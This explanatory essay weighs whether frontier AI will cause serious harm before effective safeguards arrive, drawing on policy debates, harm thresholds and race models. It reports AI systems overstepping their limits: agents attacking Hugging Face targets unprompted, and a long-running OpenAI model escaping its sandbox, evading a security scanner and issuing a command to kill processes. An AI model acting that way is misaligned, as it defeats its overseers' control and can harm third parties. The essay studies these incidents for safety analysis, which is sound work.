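# Will AI cause serious harm before effective safeguards are in place?

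## The two forecasts and what would decide between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, search the web, operate computers and answer medical and legal questions, and companies release more capable versions every few months. Criminals can misuse these systems, the systems can malfunction, and some have acted against their developers' instructions. Companies and governments try to prevent such harm with safeguards, but people in the field disagree about whether the safeguards will come in time. The *harm-first forecast* is that companies will deploy AI systems before the necessary safeguards are in place, and keep doing so until an incident injures people or does damage on a large scale. The *correction forecast* is that industry norms and experience with released systems will expose problems and lead companies to fix them in time.

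Both forecasts concern *frontier models*, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, the European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The bill became law on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year because a fixed threshold becomes outdated as models improve.

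An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. The European Commission notes that EU law does not define the term, though an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and the AI Act's existing definitions cover it. An agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting files or attacking a server, while a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only when a person acts on it.

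*Alignment* means making a model behave as its developers and users intend. It is one kind of *safeguard*, which is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm: training, filters on a model's answers, monitoring, limits on access, security, company rules and law. Even a well-aligned model needs other safeguards, because its user may intend harm. Some safeguards have to work before the public sees the model. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often months before release or without any release, and much of that use is now for AI research. *Recursive self-improvement* is when AI systems build more capable successors, which in its full form happens without human involvement.

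### The case for slowing down

The best-known recent statement of the harm-first forecast is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude frontier models. Amodei argues that money for risk prevention is no longer enough, and that developers must also slow the rate at which they improve capabilities so that prevention has time to keep up.

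Amodei gives two reasons. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help to build the next generation, and that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason is the Hugging Face incident of that summer, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage.

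The incident alone is not enough to support that inference. It is evidence that a worrying kind of misalignment exists in current models and that their limited abilities helped to keep the damage small. A forecast of serious harm also depends on how fast those abilities grow and how fast safeguards improve. If alignment improved as quickly as capability, next year's swarm would be stronger but also better behaved. Amodei believes that alignment will not keep up at the present pace, but one incident cannot settle how the two rates compare.

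His remedy is *pacing*, which means slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. It has three steps, which need not come in strict order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess both finished models and the training process. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this step require government help. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

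Calls to pause AI go back to 2023, and Amodei thinks they made little sense then. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so a laboratory that gained a year would have had little to study. Today's models show deception and cheating, which researchers can learn from. He believes spending one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

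The other half of the argument is that governments act slowly. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei invokes the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic had earlier backed laws that required only disclosure, arguing that a stricter law written too soon would miss the real dangers. By June, Amodei wanted compulsory testing by qualified third parties, modeled on aviation, and wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. He also worried that the early steps governments had taken were at least a year behind the technology.

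Amodei has a stake in this debate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei is very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale. This is an objection to letting the industry police itself, and it doesn't refute Amodei's forecast. If anything, it makes the forecast gloomier, since Karpf trusts the companies less than Amodei does. People outside Anthropic share Amodei's view. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported his proposal, and Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, complained as late as 30 November that safety too often becomes urgent only after something goes wrong.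 Wray's firm advises on AI governance, so he has an interest here too.

### The case for correction along the way

Under the correction forecast, releasing a system exposes its faults while they are still small. To protect its reputation, keep its customers and meet shared standards, the company then fixes them before they can do serious harm. In this practice, called *iterative deployment*, developers release systems in stages to learn what to fix before the next release.

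Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the commercial argument in a social media post a few days after Amodei's essay. He wrote that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", so laboratories have a natural incentive to align their models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He added that companies face "significant liability" and that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar argument at a conference that day. He said that a company that notices an unsafe product should pause and repair it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

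There is less evidence on shared standards. The Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still only exploring a joint standards body in September. Zuckerberg also called independent evaluators "industry best practice", according to Mathur (2026) in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. He and Amodei are therefore closer on outside evaluation than their quarrel suggests, but they disagree about whether companies need to slow down together.

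Zuckerberg's incentive is real, but it applies only to some faults. Customers punish a product that fails them but have no reason to punish one that helps them attack somebody else, and a model in internal deployment has no customers to react to its faults. Liability does cover harm to outsiders, but only after the damage. The Muse delay is a single case, reported by Meta itself, and it would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew which faults the extra months had removed.

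Two computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, offer a more careful version that relies less on the companies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. In slides on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." Part of the reasoning is that real-world conditions limit how fast AI can progress. As the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises the idea in Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, developers have to test a driverless car or a travel-booking agent in real conditions so that it can learn from its failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

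In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers are an awkward exception, because someone who wants to do harm can skip the slow work of fitting a new tool into an organisation. Against misuse they therefore rely on *resilience*, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. When worms first spread across the internet, they argue, defenders paid people to report vulnerabilities, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching, rather than restricting access to computers. They think restricting AI models would gain defenders a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are close behind the most advanced ones. But their optimism depends on investment that has mostly not happened yet. They name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended,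 call governments' record on resilience underwhelming, and do not expect the transition to be smooth by default.

### A scale of harm

Whether either forecast comes true depends on how much harm counts as serious. One death and the collapse of a country's banking system are both serious, but a person might predict only one of them correctly. The scale below therefore separates harm into four levels.

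| Level | Name | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near miss | An incident with little harm that could have caused serious harm in slightly different conditions |
| 2 | Injury or death of individuals | Death or grave injury, or serious damage to property or infrastructure, short of level three |
| 3 | Mass-casualty or billion-dollar event | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
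| 4 | Irreversible global harm | Worldwide damage that no later correction can undo |

Level two follows the AI Act's "serious incident", which the European Commission's text defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The scale leaves out breaches of rights because they may not involve injury or economic loss. The threshold is low because, under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes it, serious harm to health includes temporary impairment of a bodily function and any condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay.

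Level three uses the thresholds in SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The legal definition is narrower than level three because, in the text that AGORA reproduces, the model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a criminal gang used a model as a tool in a billion-dollar cyberattack and directed it closely, the attack could fall outside the legal definition. It would still belong at level three,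 because the scale measures only how much harm occurred.

Both the statute and the scale measure harm per incident, so separate injuries to a thousand users stay at level two. Anyone who looks only for a level-three event will miss harm that accumulates across incidents.

These laws barely cover near misses. Under the European law, a "serious incident" requires actual harm. California's "critical safety incident" includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Neither law has a threshold for level four. In his June essay, Amodei draws roughly the right line when he compares today's models to cars and aeroplanes, which threaten public safety, and possible later models to weaponizable nuclear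 material, which threatens humanity.

The choice of harm level largely settles the dispute before any evidence comes in. If releases expose faults, some of the people who encounter those faults may get hurt. The correction forecast is compatible with some level-two injuries, just as confidence in aviation safety is compatible with crashes, but a defender of the harm-first forecast could cite any one of those injuries as confirmation. At level three the forecasts conflict, because correction that arrives only after 50 deaths is too late, and after level-four harm no correction would be possible.

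### When a safeguard counts as effective

The harm-first forecast, that serious harm will come before effective safeguards, needs a definition of "effective" that doesn't depend on whether harm follows. Suppose a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 requests for help with a computer attack, and the one that gets through shuts down a hospital. If "effective" meant that no harm followed, this filter would be ineffective, and so would any other safeguard that failed to prevent a harm. The forecast would then amount to saying that something bad will happen some day, which hardly anyone denies. A safeguard that no one had seriously attacked would also count as effective, simply because no harm had happened yet.

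The forecast needs a test for effective safeguards that people can apply before they know the outcome. A safeguard is effective if it is in force before the dangerous use begins, someone with reason to find its faults has tested it, and those tests have shown that it works at the model's current capability.

Dangerous use can begin inside the company, so a safeguard that a developer turns on only at public release may already be late. SB 53 partly reflects this. It defines "deploying" a model as making it available to outsiders, but it requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk.

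The requirement about testers exists because a developer's own staff want to find faults but also want to ship. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help here, and he cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. He is right that supervisors need penalties behind them to change what a company does, but an evaluator without power can still establish that a safeguard fails. Replacing it with a better one depends on the company, or on a government with the blocking power that Amodei proposed in June.

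Present capability is the hardest requirement to keep up with, because a test result describes only the model that the testers had. Many company policies and some laws tie safeguards to a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which they require stronger protection. If a company measures the ability late, the protection comes late too. A common measure of general capability is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

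This test makes the harm-first forecast falsifiable. If a level-three event occurs even though the relevant safeguards met all three requirements, the forecast was wrong about the cause. If years pass without such an event while safeguards keep failing the test, that would only weakly support the correction forecast, because nobody corrected anything. Whether a safeguard "holds" is still a matter of degree, and skilled testers with a year will find more weaknesses than testers who have to rush through in a week.

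### Where the forecasts part

Nobody has to wait for a catastrophe to compare the forecasts, because they differ about smaller things that people can already observe.

One kind of evidence that would help decide between the forecasts is who finds the faults. If correction works, developers, hired testers and ordinary users find most of them, through failures that do little harm. On the harm-first forecast, victims and attackers tend to find them first. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for the harm-first forecast. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the commentator Zvi, says OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed this only after the attack. But a count of public cases would overstate how often victims find faults first, because a fault that a company finds and quietly repairs may never become public.

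The *response lag* is the time from the first occurrence of a fault to a working correction. It includes the time it takes to notice the fault, which legal deadlines leave out. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but both periods start at discovery. A company could meet every deadline for a fault that had gone unnoticed for half a year. The forecasts also depend on how the lag compares with the growth of capability. For example, a company might need three months to notice a fault and one month to repair it. If capability has to grow for a year before the same fault could do harm one level higher on the scale, the company will have repaired it well before then, but if two months of growth are enough, the fault could do that greater harm before the company notices it.

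The third difference is severity. Under the harm-first forecast, incidents of the same kind become more severe as models improve, from near misses to injuries to something larger. Under the correction forecast, they stay minor because each one leads to a repair that holds. A rising *number* of incidents fits either forecast, since more people use more systems every year. The comparison has to track one kind of fault through successive models and set a date by which the rise in severity should show, because a forecast of harm with no date can never be shown wrong. Amodei offers a timeframe for a particular scenario, 6 to 12 months from September 2026.

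A slowdown in AI development would make it harder to decide between the two forecasts. Amodei predicts trouble if capabilities keep growing at their present rate, so if companies slow down and harm does not become more severe, he can say that the slowdown worked and Zuckerberg can say that it was never needed. Deciding between those explanations would require either a period of rapid capability growth or a comparison between companies that slowed down and companies that did not.

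## Theory: how competition changes spending on safety

Amodei wants frontier companies to slow down together, while Zuckerberg thinks customers and liability already give each company enough reason to be careful. They disagree partly about what competition does to a company that would like its products to be safe. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can show when competition pushes such a company to spend less on safety and when to spend more.

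*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a *collective action problem*: every company would be better off if all were careful, yet each expects to gain by being less careful. Testing a system, studying its likely effects and holding back a doubtful release all take time and money. If the first company to market earns the most, a company that cuts its testing improves its own chance of coming first and lowers its competitors' chances, which gives them a reason to cut their testing too. Once they have all done so, their positions in the race are roughly unchanged, but their products are more dangerous.

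Competition can reduce spending on safety even when every company cares about safety. OpenAI says in its Charter that it is concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). The argument assumes that coming first is valuable, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. A company that arrives later can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its mistakes.

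### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can compensate by skipping precautions. When µ is large, though, teams usually differ so much in capability that skipping precautions seldom changes who wins.

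Only the winner builds its AI, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, *s*. The project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high without hatred, for example when a company expects to go bankrupt if it comes second.

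The model assumes that the teams reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, each knows both numbers, and enmity is 0.8. The leader would like to take complete precautions, but its score would then be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the rival could win with any safety level below 0.8. Winning with a level just under 0.8 would give the rival a payoff of almost 0.8, while letting the leader win safely would give it only 0.2 (1 minus the enmity of 0.8). The rival would therefore cut its precautions to win, so the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

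The leader only needs to cut its safety to the point where the rival no longer gains by beating it. The rival's capability is 0.2 lower, so to win it must set its safety at least 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, winning gives the rival a payoff of about *s* − 0.2, and losing gives it 0.2 × *s*. These are equal when *s* = 0.25, so the leader wins at that safety level and the chance of disaster is 75%. In general, with full information, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

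In this outcome, the leader's expected payoff is 0.25 and the rival's is 0.05. Each would get four times as much, 1 and 0.2, if they could make a binding agreement that the leader would win with complete precautions. But without enforcement, the rival would gain by breaking the agreement.

A closer race is more dangerous. If the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%. Lower enmity reduces the danger. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50%, and at an enmity of 0.2 or less the leader takes complete precautions.

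### More teams and more information

The example fixes two capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that teams might have, under three assumptions about what the teams know. With enmity at 0.8, the formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
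|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 27% | 80% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 35% | 79% | 60% |

At these settings, five teams are more dangerous than two. With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer in capability, and any one team is less likely to win without cutting corners. The exception is when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and if µ is large enough, a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. A newer result also suggests that more competitors are dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) shows that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed.

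Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team without this information can't tell whether skipping a precaution would change the result. It may be so far ahead that it would win anyway, and would be adding danger for no gain, or so far behind that it would lose anyway. A leader that knows a rival is just behind doesn't have this doubt, so it skips precautions.

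Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on µ and on enmity. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is likely to take risks only if every team is weak, which is rare when µ is large. When everyone's capability is public, the winner is likely to take risks whenever the top two teams are close in capability, however strong they are. This happens more often, so public information is more dangerous for two teams at µ = 2.

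This warning concerns knowledge of rivals' *capabilities*. The model doesn't include outsiders who check a team's precautions and report what they find, so it counts against the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes only where they would also reveal how close the competitors are.

### When the assumptions change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a lead only raises the chance of winning. They call the strength of this effect *decisiveness*. In their main simulation, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At 6, a team with a net lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When decisiveness is lower, a team gains less by cutting corners, and a team that knows it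 is far behind may stop competing.

Secrecy can also provoke a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined what happens if the risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. This is closer to AI, where several companies run frontier models and any of them could have an accident. The danger is greater in this case, because each competitor bears the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

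In both of these models, each team chooses its precautions once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), written in response to Amodei's proposal, instead lets two firms adjust their speed continuously, from a complete pause to racing at full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutions, rises at a fixed rate. In the behaviour the paper calls pacing, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a certain distance *above* the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause, unless they are already too far above the threshold, in which case both race.

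Firms can pace themselves in this way without government involvement, but doing so depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, also of two firms and a rising safety threshold, in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Information about rivals is dangerous in a single close race but useful when firms can respond to each other. Even when the leading firm paces itself, it stops some distance beyond what safety research can handle, so voluntary pacing could leave capabilities ahead of safeguards.

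Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a regulator should intervene in a race. In their model, a team that skips precautions works faster but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Suppose it works 1.5 times as fast, and the race is short with a large prize at the end. If both teams skip precautions, their average gain per unit of time is 1.5 times what it would be if both were careful, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Both being careful therefore leaves them better off only if the chance of a setback is above about 33%.

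Teams may skip precautions even when they would all be better off taking them. A careless team takes the whole prize from a careful rival, so other teams tend to copy careless ones until the chance of a setback reaches about 78%. Rules therefore help when that chance is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams choose precautions anyway, and below 33%, rules make the teams worse off.

The lower range exists because reaching the prize sooner has value in this model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an AI that arrives early is worth no more than one that arrives late, so the teams as a group never gain by skipping precautions. Han and colleagues also measure welfare by the competitors' average payoff. They found the same thresholds when competitors share the setback, but counting harm to the public would make rules worthwhile at lower risks. A company may accept a one-in-three chance of losing its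 own investment, but nobody else would accept those odds of a level-three event.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose between using a risky technology now and learning how to make it safer first. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly capable, it risks using the unsafe version, and catching up lowers the shared risk. A close race can therefore be safer, contrary to the worked example above, because a state that catches up in this model has learned enough to compete more safely. In *Racing to the Precipice*, catching up only puts pressure on the leader.

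There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment was a simplified game, and a company board with lawyers and regulators to consider may behave differently.

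### Rewards for being careful

Caution can put a company at a disadvantage, but Askell and colleagues describe three forces that reward it: customers prefer safe products, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators punish or forbid carelessness. They think these forces explain why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety.

Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both are careful about safety and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns 12 and the careful one earns nothing. Each does better by being careless whatever the other does, so both end up with 4. Now suppose lost customers and lawsuits cost a careless company 3. A careless company then earns 9 against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one, so a company can expect to earn more by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be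 careful too. If carelessness costs 5, being careful earns more whatever the rival does. A moderate penalty can therefore be enough if each company trusts the other to be careful.

Competition can even increase spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the supplier may spend too little, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates for others. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position when they sell their models to other businesses, so the result supports Zuckerberg's argument less for them than for their customers.

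Askell and colleagues doubt that the usual incentives to spend on safety are strong enough for AI. Buyers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe, and people may get hurt if buyers wait for accidents to find out. Liability is supposed to cover harm to outsiders, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million, so on financial grounds it would not spend more than that to remove the risk. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest harms, those at levels three and four. Regulation could fill the gap, but a regulator needs to understand the technology, and companies can move to another country.

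Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026) adds another reward, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A company that adopts a responsible practice attracts talented people who care about it, and its competitors adopt the practice to avoid losing them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can also copy published safety techniques.

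Recruits could plausibly pressure companies to adopt safety practices, since companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence for this is Amodei's own account, and recruits can do this only for practices they can see and value. Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice partly to show Anthropic that they would fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

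Mowshowitz's main objection is that leading the race also speeds it up. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company but that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic leads others both to race toward superintelligence and to copy its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate even at their best. On that view, spreading those practices doesn't justify speeding up the race, especially since both men agree that a company can set an example from second place.

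A small change to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows how the two effects could cancel out. Suppose responsible practices attract so many good researchers that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit. In the worked example, the leader's safety would double from 0.25 to 0.5. But if the leader's success also led its rival to invest more in capability and halve the gap, safety would fall back to 0.25. Amodei's strategy works if the first effect is larger, and neither he nor Mowshowitz has measured either effect.

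Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz would leave safety to liability alone. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei argues for adding regulation to existing liability, so that a company that complied with the new rules could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

### Directions without dates

None of these models gives the probability of a real disaster. The 75% in the worked example comes from a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, both invented. Nobody knows the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, or how much speed either company gains by skipping a month of tests. The models don't give a date either, because *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't include time, and Han and colleagues count development steps without saying how long a step takes. A "disaster" in these models also doesn't correspond to any one level of harm.

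Theory can indicate which way competition pushes a company under particular conditions. If being first is valuable, precautions take time and a rival is close, competition pushes the company toward less safety, which supports the forecast that serious harm will come before effective safeguards. This pressure weakens or reverses if customers can recognise a safe product, if companies pay for the harm they cause, or if rivals can see each other slow down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that competition does not always reduce safety, and that its effects have to be established in each setting. For frontier AI, that means finding out whether companies shorten their tests when a competitor is about to release a model, and whether they lengthen them when they have a comfortable lead.

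## Theory: when learning from failures prevents serious harm

The strongest theoretical argument for the correction forecast is that nobody, however careful, can foresee most of the ways a new technology will fail, so people make it safe by using it, seeing it fail and fixing it. If that is right, holding back AI systems delays the harm but also delays learning how to prevent it.

### Trial and error

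In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended learning from failures as a general policy toward risk. He contrasted *anticipation*, in which a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage, with *resilience*, which means coping with dangers after they appear and learning to recover from them. In a passage that the blogger marhar (2007) reproduces, his example of anticipation is a ban on certain medical drugs, and his example of resilience is a drug industry that can create new drugs for new diseases.

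Wildavsky also called the two approaches "trial without error" and "trial and error", according to *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work. Under trial without error, nobody may try something until they have shown it will do no harm. Wildavsky thought this usually makes people less safe. Nobody can test for a danger they haven't thought of, and fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from. A ban can also replace one risk with another, as when patients go without a drug that would have helped more of them than it hurt.

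Software security fits his argument well. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found software vulnerabilities at a superhuman scale for years, and that anyone can download them. Attackers could use these tools, but so could defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. The tools became a standard part of defence. They also admit that the internet's early lessons were painful, since for a while 15-year-olds could bring down the largest shopping sites and search engines.

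Wildavsky did not recommend trial and error for everything. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, a society would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. A follower of Wildavsky could therefore support Amodei's pacing proposal if they believed frontier AI had put society in that position.

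### Iterative deployment at OpenAI

OpenAI's early approach was closer to anticipation. In 2019 it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. *How we think about safety and alignment*, an OpenAI post from early 2025, explains that the company then expected powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, the weak systems before the jump are useful mainly for practising caution. OpenAI later came to expect a long series of gradually more useful systems, with developers able to learn from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

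The company had already given another reason for releasing systems in stages. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* says that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that firsthand experience has brought more people into the discussion about how to adopt it.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of using the 2025 post to rewrite its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Evidence about a new model is usually ambiguous, so the company will release most doubtful models if delaying them requires proof of danger, but few if releasing them requires proof of safety.

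The best-documented success of the doctrine happened inside OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work by itself for very long periods, which OpenAI first used internally on a limited scale and under monitoring. In one evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on the public site GitHub. The model was running in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, the model got around a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

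OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, as of 20 July 2026, it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards.

That is how correction is supposed to work, but the evidence is limited and comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI tested the repair by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. They missed a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. A repair that works on the failures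 that prompted it may also not stop an unfamiliar one, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same summer.

OpenAI has since made anticipating harm a larger part of its approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally the documentation would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists separate protections for research, internal use and public release. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote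 that there was reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

The company still believes in iterative deployment, and wrote in its July post that the episode with the long-running model reinforced the practice's value. But while it emphasised learning from public use in 2025, by late 2026 it wanted evidence of safety before a model had finished training.

### Slow adoption and the time to adapt

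Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that society will have time to learn from failures because AI will spread slowly. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and people have to change their habits and workplaces to use them. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the methods improve suddenly. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

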